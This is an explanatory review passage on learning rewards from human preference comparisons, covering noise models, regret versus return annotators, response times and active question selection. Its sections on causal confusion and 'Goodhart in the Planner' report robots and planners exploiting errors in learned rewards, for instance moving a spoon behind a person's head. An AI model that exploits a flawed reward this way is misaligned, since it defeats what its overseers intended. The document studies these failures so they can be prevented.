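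In the earlier example, suppose outcomes A and B have equal probability in one environment and probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 in another. If the data show that the action has an expected reward of 4 in both environments, then A and B must each be worth 4. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) credit Cao and colleagues with showing in 2021 that combining environments also reduces the ambiguity when the data are demonstrations.

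Absolute judgements can provide information about rewards that comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each answer's reward as a bell curve and shows that comparisons alone do not determine its mean and standard deviation. Also asking how often the answer exceeds each of two fixed levels of quality gives two equations for these two unknowns. If an answer exceeds level 0 in 84% of judgements and level 1 in 50%, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1. In a simulation in the paper, the method with the added levels recovered both quantities, while methods that used only comparisons did not.

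Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the same idea on the constants for prompts. They trained otherwise identical reward models on groups of four rated answers, using three versions of the loss. The first used only the differences between ratings within a prompt, so it left the constants free. The second also required the average score for each prompt to match its average rating. The third was a control that used average ratings shuffled between prompts.

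On 1,123 new prompts, the larger model trained with the correct averages selected answers rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by the model without averages, and 0.111 points higher than those selected by the model with shuffled averages. The advantage appeared with every random seed. The model without averages selected worse answers even though it ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better, putting 76.1% of pairs in the right order compared with 75.3%.

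## Why can inconsistent answers reveal more than consistent ones?

An annotator who always picks the segment with the higher return gives the same answer whether the gap is large or tiny. Her answers reveal the order of the segments (ordinal information) but not the sizes of the gaps (cardinal information). An annotator who follows logistic choice sometimes picks the worse segment, and how often she does so indicates the size of the gap. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons leave the reward less ambiguous than noiseless ones.

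Noiseless comparisons never reveal the scale of the reward, and what else they fail to determine depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the comparisons can't rule out any change to the reward that preserves the order of rewards on single transitions and keeps zero rewards at zero. In the best case, only the scale and the rewards of impossible transitions remain unknown. Comparing sums of rewards can reveal relative sizes even without noise. Suppose one step has a reward of 2.5, and the agent can repeat another step that has a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, two repeats are worth 1.9 and three are worth 2.71, so an annotator who never errs ranks the single step between them.

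### Two tasks in which the order is not enough

Knox and colleagues describe a task with one decision, between a safe action that yields 0 and a risky action that is equally likely to lose 10 or win a fixed amount. If the win is 9, the risky action averages −0.5, so the agent should play safe. If the win is 11, it averages 0.5, so the agent should take the risk.

An annotator who judges outcomes by return and makes no errors prefers the win to the safe outcome, and the safe outcome to the loss. She gives the same answers whether the win is worth 9 or 11. If its true value is 11, a learner with unlimited answers from her could still estimate 9, match every label, and choose the wrong action.

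Their other example involves no chance. An agent in cell A can leave the task directly, with a reward of −10, or step to cell B and leave from there. Every other step has the same reward. If that reward is −1, going through B gives a total of −2 and is better than the direct exit. If it is −9, going through B gives a total of −18 and the direct exit is better. An annotator who compares single steps gives the same answers in both cases, because she is indifferent between the ordinary steps and prefers any of them to the direct exit.

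Longer segments do not remove the problem if the indirect route is longer too. Suppose segments have two steps, the indirect route has three, and a direct exit carries a penalty of 10. Two ordinary steps beat the direct exit whether the penalty per step is 1 or 4, since they total 2 or 8. But the whole route totals 3 or 12, so it beats the direct exit only when the penalty per step is 1. Knox and colleagues give a construction of this kind for any fixed segment length.

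Noiseless regret comparisons distinguish the possible rewards in both examples because the annotator takes the best action into account. With a win of 11, the risky action has a regret of 0 whatever its outcome, and the safe action has a regret of 0.5, so she prefers both the win and the loss to the safe outcome. With a win of 9, she prefers the safe outcome to both. In the corridor, the direct exit has a regret of 8 if each ordinary step has a reward of -1, and 0 if each has a reward of -9.

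Knox and colleagues say that the regret model can learn a cardinal utility function. In the risky task, however, noiseless regret answers show only whether the win is above or below 10, so wins of 11 and 1,000 produce identical labels. That is enough to choose the right action at these odds, but not at others. The regret model's advantage also depends on averaging over outcomes. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a version of regret based on the actual outcome fails in the risky task, as return does.

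### How many reversals does it take?

Now suppose the annotator judges by return with logistic noise. The learner knows the temperature, knows that the loss is 10, and has to decide whether the win is 9 or 11. At temperature 1, the annotator prefers the safe outcome to a win of 9 about 1.2 times in 10,000, and to a win of 11 about 0.17 times in 10,000. With unlimited labels, the learner could use these frequencies to determine which win is correct. With 1,000 labels, the annotator would most likely never prefer the safe outcome to the win in either case.

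The table shows the preference rates at several temperatures and roughly how many labels the learner needs to keep its chance of error to at most 5% either way.

| Temperature | Prefers a win of 9 to safe | Prefers a win of 11 to safe | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.988% | 99.998% | 63,000 |
| 4 | 90.5% | 94.0% | 600 |
| 10 | 71.1% | 75.0% | 1,400 |
| 100 | 52.2% | 52.7% | 110,000 |

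More noise helps only up to a point. Reversals are too rare at temperature 1, and answers are nearly random at temperature 100. Labels are most informative when the reward gap is about 2.4 times the temperature, which gives a reversal rate of about 8%. An experimenter cannot set an annotator's temperature but can choose which outcomes to compare. At temperature 1, it would be better to connect the win and the safe outcome through a chain of comparisons between outcomes two or three points apart than to compare the two directly.

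If the temperature is unknown, a preference rate of 71.1% could come from a win of 9 at temperature 10 or a win of 11 at temperature 12.2, so the learner also needs comparisons between the safe outcome and the loss. At temperature 10, the annotator prefers the safe outcome to the loss 73.1% of the time. This falls between the 71.1% for a win of 9 and the 75.0% for a win of 11, so the order of the two rates shows whether the win exceeds the loss. This takes about 2,800 labels on each pair, four times the total needed if the temperature were known. The scale of the reward remains unknown, but no policy depends on it.

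Reversals do not solve the corridor example when annotators compare single steps, because adding a constant to every reward does not change those comparisons. Reversals do help with two-step segments if the learner treats rewards after the exit as zero. A segment that exits from the last cell and then stays put includes only one step penalty, so its total reward is one penalty higher than that of two ordinary steps. At temperature 1, an annotator prefers the exiting segment 73% of the time if the penalty is 1 and 98% of the time if it is 4.

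### The shape of the noise

Skalse and colleagues caution that their results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. Suppose an annotator prefers the better outcome 75% of the time in one comparison and 99% of the time in another. Under logistic noise, the reward gaps are log 3 and log 99, a ratio of 4.2. If the noise is normally distributed, the gaps are 0.67 and 2.33 standard deviations, a ratio of 3.4.

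The noise distribution a learner assumes can change its decision. Suppose the annotator prefers a win to the safe outcome 99% of the time and the safe outcome to a loss 75% of the time, and the risky action wins one time in five. The risk is worth taking only if the reward gap between the win and the safe outcome is more than four times the gap between the safe outcome and the loss. A learner takes the risk if it assumes logistic noise but not if it assumes normal noise. At even odds, the two learners would agree, because the decision would depend only on which gap is larger.

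Economists have met the same difficulty. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites a 2000 study by Buschena and Zilberman in which the theory of choice that the data supported depended on assumptions about noise. The data favoured alternatives to expected utility if noise was assumed to be equal in all choices, but no alternative improved on expected utility once the noise could vary.

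There is good evidence that reversals become rarer as gaps grow. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this one of the most robust facts in psychology for questions with an objectively correct answer, such as which of two sounds is louder. They also cite a 1951 experiment by Mosteller and Nogee that found the same pattern in people's choices between bets. This evidence supports a rising curve but doesn't establish its exact shape.

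### What survives when the curve is unknown

Without some assumption about noise, choice frequencies reveal nothing about preferences. Suppose an annotator values clip X 1 point more than clip Y on 75% of occasions and 7 points less on the rest. She chooses X three times out of four, although X is worth 1 point less to her on average. If the noise is symmetric, the clip she chooses more often is the better one. If the same unknown curve also relates the gap in value to choice frequency for every pair, a higher frequency means a larger gap, which is enough to settle the risky choice at even odds.

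If the same curve relates reward gaps to choice rates for every pair, comparing three or more options can reveal more about the size of those gaps. Kallus (2025) uses the fact that gaps add up in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*. Suppose people choose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% of the time, and A over C 90% of the time. The gap between A and C must then be twice the gap between A and B, whatever the curve's shape. Comparisons among many options of different quality extend this measurement along the whole curve.

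If two reward functions both fit the data, each with its own curve, then some increasing function m must convert the gaps under one reward into the gaps under the other. Since gaps add up under both, m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v), and the only increasing functions with this property are straight lines through zero. The two rewards therefore differ only in scale and in a constant for each prompt. The proof requires prompts with at least three answers, all compared with one another, and gaps that cover the range finely.

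The curves can differ only slightly. In the example above, normal noise would give 91.1% instead of 90% for A over C. Even if the 75% rates were known exactly, the learner would need about 7,000 labels on that pair to tell the two curves apart with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

Kallus tested methods that learn a policy without assuming a curve. The synthetic test had 1,000 runs, each with 1,000 comparisons among ten actions. The labels came from a mixture of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions, which produces a flat stretch around a gap of zero when the shift is large. With no shift, the new methods did well, and so did Direct Preference Optimization, which assumes logistic choice. Direct Preference Optimization's average reward fell as the shift grew, while a method that estimates the curve from the data did best throughout. A test with a small language model and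 5,000 prompts showed a similar pattern, but it had only four repetitions, and Kallus advises reading it qualitatively. Its labels came from an existing reward model rather than from people, so neither test measures how far human choices depart from the logistic curve.

All this requires the same curve for every pair. If the noise can vary from pair to pair, and we assume only that the better option in each pair wins more than half the time, comparisons again identify only the signs of the gaps when the reward function is flexible. Kallus notes that sizes may still be recoverable up to scale if the gap is a linear function of known features. *Sign-SZPO (2025)* estimates only which trajectory in a pair has the higher reward, then takes a majority vote to decide which of two policies is better. In the risky task, that vote would tie whether the win is 9 or 11, because half the outcomes beat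 the safe one in both cases.

### Choices between gambles

Choices between gambles can reveal how much more a person prefers one outcome to another, even when their answers are consistent. In Skalse and colleagues' version, the annotator compares two lotteries (probability distributions over complete trajectories) and always prefers the one with the higher expected return. These choices determine as much about the reward as logistic comparisons of complete trajectories do, except for its scale. The proof builds on von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that consistent preferences between lotteries determine a utility function except for its scale and zero point.

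In the risky task, the experimenter could ask the annotator to choose between the safe outcome and a gamble that wins with probability q and otherwise loses 10. The annotator is indifferent when q = 10/(10 + win), which is 0.526 for a win of 9 and 0.476 for a win of 11. One question at even odds is enough to distinguish these two cases. Ten questions, each halving the remaining range, locate the point of indifference to within a tenth of a percentage point. A regret annotator in effect answers only the question at the environment's own odds.

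The method replaces an assumption about noise with one about how people treat risk. If an annotator dislikes gambles for their own sake, or misjudges probabilities, the learned reward will wrongly reflect this. Annotators would also need more effort to judge gambles between long trajectories than to compare two clips.

### Stated strength of preference

Annotators can also say how much better one answer is than another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm using only noiseless binary labels can always pick the best of a set of feasible language models. In the paper's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on a single prompt, an improvement worth 100, while another improves the answers to two other prompts by 0.2 each. The second model wins more comparisons but is much worse overall.

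They also object to inferring how strong a preference is from how often people express it. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and nearly everyone would choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice. A logistic choice model therefore assigns similar reward gaps to both pairs, although the medical choice matters far more. Their objection is that frequency does not measure importance at all, so it applies even with unlimited data. They add that most datasets contain only one label per pair, so nobody can observe the frequency directly. This second point is less decisive, because a reward model can pool evidence from many similar pairs.

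Their alternative is to ask how much the annotator would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five annotators gave these hypothetical amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, and reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. The amount was 6.34 for a pair in which the rejected answer was only a spreadsheet error code, and 0.13 for one in which both answers were accurate. A model trained on the amounts predicted those for new pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained on binary choices. The amounts are therefore more than noise, but the test favours the model trained on the same kind of data, and it cannot establish that willingness to pay equals the hidden reward.

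Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the figures contradict the Bradley-Terry model because their distribution is more peaked than a logistic one. This argument is weak because the model's assumption is about the noise in choices on a given pair, whereas the distribution of gaps across pairs depends on which pairs the researchers collected.

Many datasets grade preferences with labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Developers have often assigned numbers to these grades by hand, for instance margins of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead learn the thresholds between grades together with the reward. On new data, their models predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. The likelihood still assumes a logistic curve, and here too, perfectly consistent data can't determine the scale of the reward.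 The researchers prove that if a reward and a set of thresholds place every training example in its correct grade, the fit has no finite solution without a penalty on large values. Scaling up the rewards and thresholds together keeps improving the likelihood, because there are no errors to limit the scale.

### Response times

People usually decide faster when one option is much better, so the time they take can show the size of a gap even when they never choose the worse option. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the reward gap g, with random fluctuations. The annotator answers when the evidence reaches a barrier at +a or −a. This gives

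P(first option chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ag)), and mean time = a · tanh(ag) / g.

The choices alone follow the logistic model. If choosing the first option counts as +1 and choosing the second counts as −1, the mean choice is tanh(ag). Dividing this by the mean time gives g/a.

With a = 1/2, the choices match logistic choice at temperature 1. The mean response time is 0.056 units when the annotator compares the safe outcome with a win of 9, and 0.045 units when the win is 11. Telling these two wins apart would take about 55 answers with exact response times, or 63,000 without them. More generally, Sawarni and colleagues prove that for linear rewards, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when the learner uses only choices, but only polynomially when it also uses response times. *ResponseRank* cites experiments in which response times improved predictions of choices outside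 the data.

The gain depends on separating deliberation time from reading time. If the learner overestimates reading time by just 18% of the average deliberation time, a win of 9 looks like a win of 11. Sawarni and colleagues treat reading time as known in their main analysis, and state that their loss function makes errors in it matter only to second order. They note that reading time is often constant for images but may vary with the text in language tasks. An annotator who reads two long answers may spend far more time reading than deciding.

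Response times can also support a more modest conclusion with fewer assumptions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume only that larger momentary gaps produce faster answers. If the answers given within any time limit include at least as many for X as for Y, then X is at least as good on average, whatever the distribution of the noise. In the earlier example, where X is better by 1 on most occasions and worse by 7 on the rest, the fastest answers all favour Y, so the test is inconclusive. A learner that assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that X is better.

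## How well is a known reward recovered from limited data?

The identifiability theorems assume unlimited answers about every possible pair, but a real project has a few hundred or a few thousand answers about whichever pairs somebody collected. Synthetic tests can measure how much of the reward a preference model recovers from such limited data.

### One hundred random grid tasks

Knox and colleagues compared the return and regret models on 100 randomly generated grid worlds of 15 to 150 cells. In each one, an agent moves one cell at a time and receives a reward of -1 for an ordinary step. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or, in some tasks, a failure cell. Other cells carry small bonuses or penalties. Moves are deterministic.

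Each segment consisted of a random starting cell and three random actions. At each dataset size, both learners received the same pairs of segments, but each learner's labels came from a program that compared segments by the measure that learner assumed, either return or regret. The programs followed logistic choice in one version of the test and always chose the better segment in another. The researchers computed an optimal policy for each learned reward and scored it with the ground-truth reward, on a scale where random actions earn 0 and an optimal policy earns 1. They counted any score above 0.9 as near-optimal.

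The table shows the number of tasks, out of 100, in which each learner produced a near-optimal policy.

| Comparisons | Regret | Return | Only regret | Only return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 | 26 | 12 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 | 17 | 7 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 | 18 | 8 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 | 14 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 | 8 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 | 8 | 3 |

Knox and colleagues do not state whether these counts come from noisy or noiseless labels, but they report that the regret model did better at every dataset size with both kinds. The difference in average return had a p-value below 0.05 in 12 of 14 comparisons and below 0.01 in eight. The two comparisons that did not reach p < 0.05 used datasets of only three pairs.

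The regret learner succeeded in 90 tasks with 100 comparisons, and the return learner needed 1,000 comparisons to succeed in as many. The absolute numbers partly reflect an easy test. Three comparisons were enough in about half the tasks, so many of the tasks must be easy, and each learner already knew which features of a cell could affect the reward, so it had to estimate only a handful of numbers.

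Each learner received labels of the kind it assumed, so the test measures how informative the two kinds of label are, not which kind people give.

A corridor example shows why regret labels can be more informative than return labels. Suppose every step has a reward of −1, and neither of two three-step segments reaches the door. Both have a return of −3, so an annotator who judges by return picks one at random. If one segment moves towards the door at every step and the other moves away from it, their regrets are 0 and 6, and an annotator who judges by regret prefers the first with probability 0.998. This annotator already knows the best route, so her answer gives the learner information about the door even though neither segment reaches it. A learner that uses return labels can find out what the door is worth only from segments that go through it.

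The datasets also helped the return learner by including segments that end early. These segments make it possible to determine a constant added to the reward at every step, which comparisons between segments of equal length cannot do. Without the segments that end early, the return learner's results were worse, while the regret learner's did not noticeably change.

### Chance outcomes and longer segments

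The 100 tasks were deterministic. For a second test, Knox and colleagues built 5 × 5 grids with one safe exit worth 50 and one or more risky exits, each equally likely to produce a win or a loss. Each learner received 3,000 pairs. The table shows the number of tasks, out of ten, in which each learner found a near-optimal policy.

| Win | Loss | Average of risky exit | Regret, with or without noise | Return, no noise | Return, noise |
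|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50 | −24.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | −50 | 475 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | −1 | 49.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | −1,000 | −450 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Two of these conditions are not very demanding. With a win of 1 and a loss of −50, both outcomes are worse than the safe exit, so ranking the outcomes is enough to identify the better exit. With a win of 100 and a loss of −1, the risky and safe exits are worth almost the same, so choosing wrongly loses little reward. The other two conditions resemble the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action, because the safe exit lies between the win and the loss. The return learner failed all 20 of those tasks when its labels had no noise.

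Noise helped it in only one of the two conditions, and it is unclear why it helped there. The gap between the win and the safe exit was 50, so at temperature 1 the labels would contain almost no reversals. The result may depend on how the fitting procedure happened to resolve the ambiguity.

Knox and colleagues also varied segment length from 1 to 20 steps. (They report 30 tasks for this test in the text but 100 in the captions.) When labels had no noise, the regret learner did better than the return learner at lengths below 10, better or about equally well at 10, and about equally well or slightly worse at 20. With noisy labels, it generally did better at all lengths. Longer segments clearly helped the return learner when labels had no noise, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 between length and success, and helped it somewhat when labels were noisy. Segment length made little difference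 to the regret learner.

The researchers suggest that longer segments cover more of the environment but make it harder to work out which step deserved the credit. Longer segments also reach the end of the episode more often, where the two models become more alike because there is no future value left to include in regret. An experimenter who expects people to judge by return therefore has a reason to show them longer segments.

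### How a learner estimates regret

To calculate regret, a learner needs the best return achievable from each state, and this depends on the reward it is trying to learn. In principle, it would have to solve the task again after every small change to the reward. Knox and colleagues avoid this with successor features, a technique that Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2016.

The technique assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features,

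r(s, a, s′) = w · φ(s, a, s′),

where φ lists the features of a step (such as whether it reaches the goal or passes a coin) and w holds the unknown weights. For any fixed policy π, let ψ(π, s, a) be the expected total of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. The expected return is then w · ψ(π, s, a). The totals in ψ depend on the policy and the environment but not on the weights, so the learner can compute them once and reuse them for any reward.

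The full procedure has five steps:

1. Draw many sets of reward weights at random and compute an optimal policy for each.
2. Store the successor features ψ of every distinct policy in a library.
3. For the current estimate of w, calculate the value of every policy in the library, and use the highest value in each state as an estimate of the optimal value V(s). Estimate Q(s, a) in the same way.
4. Add up V(s) − Q(s, a) over each segment to estimate its regret, convert the regrets to choice probabilities, and compute the cross-entropy loss.
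5. Adjust w to reduce the loss, and return to step 3.

Suppose the only features are steps taken and coins passed. From some cell, policy A reaches the goal in 2 steps without passing a coin, and policy B takes 4 steps and passes 3 coins. If the reward is −1 per step and +1 per coin, A has a value of −2 and B has a value of −1. If the learner changes the reward per step to −2, the values become −4 and −5, and A is now better. The learner can calculate the new values from the same step and coin counts, without planning again.

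The estimate of V is too low if the library lacks the best policy. For example, if a third route takes 3 steps and passes 3 coins, the true optimal value under the first set of weights is 0, but a learner without that route in its library estimates −1. The actual algorithm replaces the maximum with a weighted average that strongly favours the best policy in the library, because gradient-based fitting needs a smooth function.

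Knox and colleagues kept drawing reward weights until 300 draws in a row produced no new policy. For one 10 × 10 task, this gave a policy library built from 70 reward functions. They then removed every policy that was optimal for the ground-truth reward, since a real learner would be unlikely to have one. The regret learner's results therefore do not depend on having such a policy in its library.

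The method is slower than fitting returns, which only requires adding up rewards. Its loss was also unstable, repeatedly falling and then jumping, so the researchers kept the weights with the lowest loss from the whole run. They warn that a reward with more features might need held-out data to prevent overfitting.

For large systems, the harder problem is building the library of policies. A computer can quickly find an optimal policy for a random reward in a small grid, but training one policy for a complex robot can take days, and random rewards may yield no policy that behaves sensibly. The learner also needs features in which the reward is linear. Knox and colleagues suggest, but did not test, taking these features from the last hidden layer of a neural network and adding a policy to the library whenever the learned reward has changed enough to need one. They note that early methods for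 inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, also had to solve a task repeatedly while fitting the reward, and that researchers have since found ways to scale them. The problem doesn't arise for single answers to a prompt, because the return and regret models are then the same.

### Features that vary together

More comparisons help only if they differ in the respects that matter. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, one clip shows a large red box and the other a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large red box. A reward for redness explains her answers as well as a reward for size.

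Let the reward be w₁ × size + w₂ × redness, and suppose one clip is higher than the other by 1 on both features. The gap in score is then w₁ + w₂, so even unlimited labels on pairs like this determine only the sum. If the true weights are 1 and 0, the weights 0 and 1 fit equally well, and so do −2 and 3. A learner that penalizes large weights would choose 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a large blue box and a small red one the same score.

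In practice, features usually favour the same option in most comparisons but not all. If size and colour favour different options in one pair out of 100, only that pair shows which matters more. The learner then needs about 50 times as many pairs to measure the difference between their weights as it would if the features disagreed half the time. Its predictions on new pairs of the same kind can still be very accurate, because 99 out of 100 of them don't depend on which feature matters more.

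### Accurate predictions and a wrong reward

In 2022, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* showed that preference learning can recover a known reward poorly in simulated robot tasks, even with the paper's largest set of synthetic comparisons. The researchers trained a neural network on the comparisons and measured its accuracy on held-out pairs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another, as a baseline, on the true reward.

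| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Errors in the learned reward, rather than failures of policy training, explain these results. In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the bad policy than to the policy trained on the true reward. In the feeding task, for instance, the learned reward gave the bad policy 277 and the policy trained on the true reward 124, while the true reward gave them −27 and 129.

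In the feeding task, nearly all the clips showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front, so moving further in that direction almost always brought it closer. The network learned to reward the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of its absolute value. The two are equivalent in front of the face, but the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves behind the head, so the trained robot moved it there. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the held-out clips, but not when the arm was also spinning fast.

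Irrelevant inputs made this worse. The true reward for reaching depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the movement, but the network also received joint angles and speeds. When the researchers removed these inputs, the policy improved greatly, and performance fell almost linearly as more of them were left in. The problem was hardly visible in accuracy on held-out pairs, which in some experiments rose while the policy became worse. Some models with over 99% accuracy still produced poor policies.

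Researchers call this causal confusion because the learned reward depends on something that accompanied the preferred behaviour without being the reason for the preference. One remedy, from Hwang and colleagues, is to ask annotators for a short explanation of each preference, such as "it picks up the large box". A language model converts the explanation to a direction in the space where the reward model represents clips. Training then makes the reward model predict the preference from the part of each clip's representation that lies along this direction, and discourages it from using the rest.

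Hwang and colleagues tested the method on tasks where size and colour went together in training and then swapped in the test. They report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods after such shifts, and up to twice the policy performance on new tasks. These are best cases, but the idea is sound because a reason supplies information that the comparisons lack. If an annotator says she chose an option "because it's larger", the learner can tell that size mattered rather than colour, even if no pair separates the two. But the reason has to be complete, because if she mentions size and forgets that she also cares about speed, the learner could discount speed even though it belongs in the reward.

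### Planners that search for mistakes

A policy trained on a learned reward visits states that the labelled clips did not cover, and a planner can do the same without further training. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied a robot controller that repeatedly generates 256 possible plans, scores each with a learned reward, and acts on a weighted average of them. The plans are random variations on the behaviour of a cloned policy, one trained to imitate earlier demonstrations. A gentle search weights the plans nearly equally, while a hard search puts nearly all the weight on those with the highest scores.

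In one task, a simulated arm had to open a drawer. One of the two researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without seeing their true rewards. Where he expressed a preference, he agreed with the true ranking 97.6% of the time, and the reward model trained on his answers predicted held-out labels with 97% accuracy. Using the learned reward, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search but never with hard search. The same hard search with the true reward always opened the drawer and earned 1,090, compared with 898 for the cloned policy, so the failure came from the learned reward.

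The 55 pairs that he could not tell apart seem to be part of the reason. When the researchers ordered all 300 pairs by their true returns, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they kept only the pairs he had decided, also in true order, it never opened the drawer. The planner was choosing among similar plans, and the close comparisons showed how to rank them. Measuring accuracy only on clear preferences has the drawback of leaving out these comparisons.

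Bakshi and Bose also measured how well the learned rewards ranked the plans that the controller considered. A model trained on 500 synthetic drawer labels was 88% accurate on held-out labels, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns of those plans. They prove that someone who knows only how widely the reward model's errors vary across the plans can't guarantee that choosing by the learned reward helps unless this correlation is positive.

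In a window-opening task, however, harder search improved results at every number of labels. In other tasks, more labels of the same kind had mixed effects. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search no longer did harm in the drawer task, but it still reduced the return from 977 to 319 in a task that required sliding a plate. The experiments used small networks in simulation, and most results were based on 10 runs, so the exact figures matter less than the repeated gap between held-out accuracy and performance.

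### An error bound and its coverage term

Bakshi and Bose combine their result with an earlier theorem to bound the error of a reward learned from n comparisons. They assume that the labels follow logistic choice exactly and that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. With probability at least 1 − δ,

σ² ≤ c² K [(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + μB²].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the learned reward's error across the plans being considered. An error that is the same for every plan does not count, because it cannot change which plan looks best. B limits the size of the true weights, c is a constant, and μ is any positive number that prevents division by zero in the definition of K.

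The coverage term K is the largest value of a ratio over all weighted combinations of the features, such as size minus redness, with the weights scaled to a standard length. The numerator is the combination's variance across the plans. The denominator is its average squared difference within the labelled pairs, plus μ. K therefore depends only on the combination that varies most across the plans compared with the training data.

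Suppose size and redness vary independently across the plans, each with a variance of 1, and each differs by exactly 1 between the two clips of every labelled pair. If the two differences have opposite signs in half the labelled pairs, K is about 1. If they have opposite signs in only one pair out of 100, K is about 50. The first term in the bound is proportional to K/n, so the learner then needs about 50 times as many labels for the same guarantee. If the differences never have opposite signs, K is 1/μ and the second term equals c²B², so no number of labels brings the bound below that level.

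The factor γ accounts for comparisons that are too easy. It equals 1 / (2 + e^−x + e^x), where x is the highest score that the assumptions allow for a segment. The factor 1/γ² in the bound rises from about 26 when x is 1 to about 22,600 when x is 5, because reversals become rare. Since the bound covers the worst case, it will usually overstate the number of labels needed. It is more useful for showing that the variety of the labelled pairs can matter as much as their number, and that how much variety is enough depends on the behaviour the agent will later consider.

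### Choosing the questions

If random pairs leave some combinations of features untested, a learner can choose its questions instead. A common rule is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain. The learner keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far, and looks for a pair on which they disagree confidently:

gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the reward were known.

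Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. If both predict the same probability that the annotator will choose the first clip, her answer cannot distinguish them, whether that probability is 95% or 50%, even though her answer is much more uncertain at 50%. If one predicts 95% and the other 5%, the uncertainty about her answer is 1 bit, and 0.29 bits would remain if the reward were known, so her answer provides 0.71 bits of information about the reward on average.

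The rule depends on the learner's starting beliefs. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studied a simulated robot arm that first learns from ten demonstrations by a person who neglects one or two relevant features, such as the distance between a coffee cup and a nearby person. An ordinary active learner treats the demonstrations as evidence about every feature, so it starts with misleading beliefs about the neglected ones and uses its first questions to correct them. Their method identifies the neglected features and discards what the demonstrations seemed to show about them. It also assumes that features a language model judges irrelevant have weights close to zero.

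After five questions, the true reward of the trajectories ranked highest by the new method was on average 13.0% better than that of the ordinary active learner's top choices. The average improvement was 11.3% after ten questions, and the largest in any one setting was 30.8%, after four questions. Both learners chose their questions by information gain, so these figures measure the value of better starting beliefs, not how much active questions improve on random ones.

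Merker and colleagues also had the robot tell people which feature it was uncertain about. Twelve participants answered ten questions for each task under each condition. Both the corrected beliefs and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and each worked better with the other. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, which is help a real user would lack.

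In simulation, when one feature had been neglected, rewards learned with explanations improved quickly at first but became worse with more questions. If annotators attend only to the distance from a person, their answers don't show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest having annotators attend to more features as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't tested this.

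Comparisons can also be drawn from the behaviour that the learned reward produces. Bakshi and Bose had 500 synthetic labels for the drawer task. They trained a reward model on 250 ordinary pairs, ran the planner with it, and used the other 250 labels on clips of what the planner did. Hard search then earned an average of 834 and opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs. With 500 ordinary pairs, it had earned 504 and opened the drawer in 11 of 20. When the planner also penalised plans on which five separately trained reward models disagreed, it earned 975 and opened the drawer every time, about as well as it did with 2,000 ordinary labels.

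## What is learned when annotators judge by regret and the learner assumes return?

In most of the synthetic tests so far, the learner assumed the same preference model that produced its labels. With human annotators, the assumed model may not match how they judge, and most developers assume that they judge by return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out what a learner with this assumption learns if the annotators judge by regret.

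Both preference models have the same form. For some function g that scores a single step,

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂)),

where G is the sum of g(s, a) over a segment's steps. If annotators judge by return, g is the reward. If they judge by regret, g is the optimal advantage, because a segment's regret is minus the sum of its optimal advantages. The learner fits g by minimising the same cross-entropy loss in both cases, and the calculation does not depend on what anyone calls g. A learner with plenty of labels from regret annotators therefore estimates the optimal advantage and mistakes it for a reward.

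In the corridor where every step has a reward of −1, the advantage is 0 for a step towards the door and −2 for a step away, so a regret annotator prefers the step towards the door 88% of the time. The learner, assuming return, infers that the rewards of the two steps differ by 2, when the ground-truth reward is the same for both.

### Why an exact advantage works as a reward

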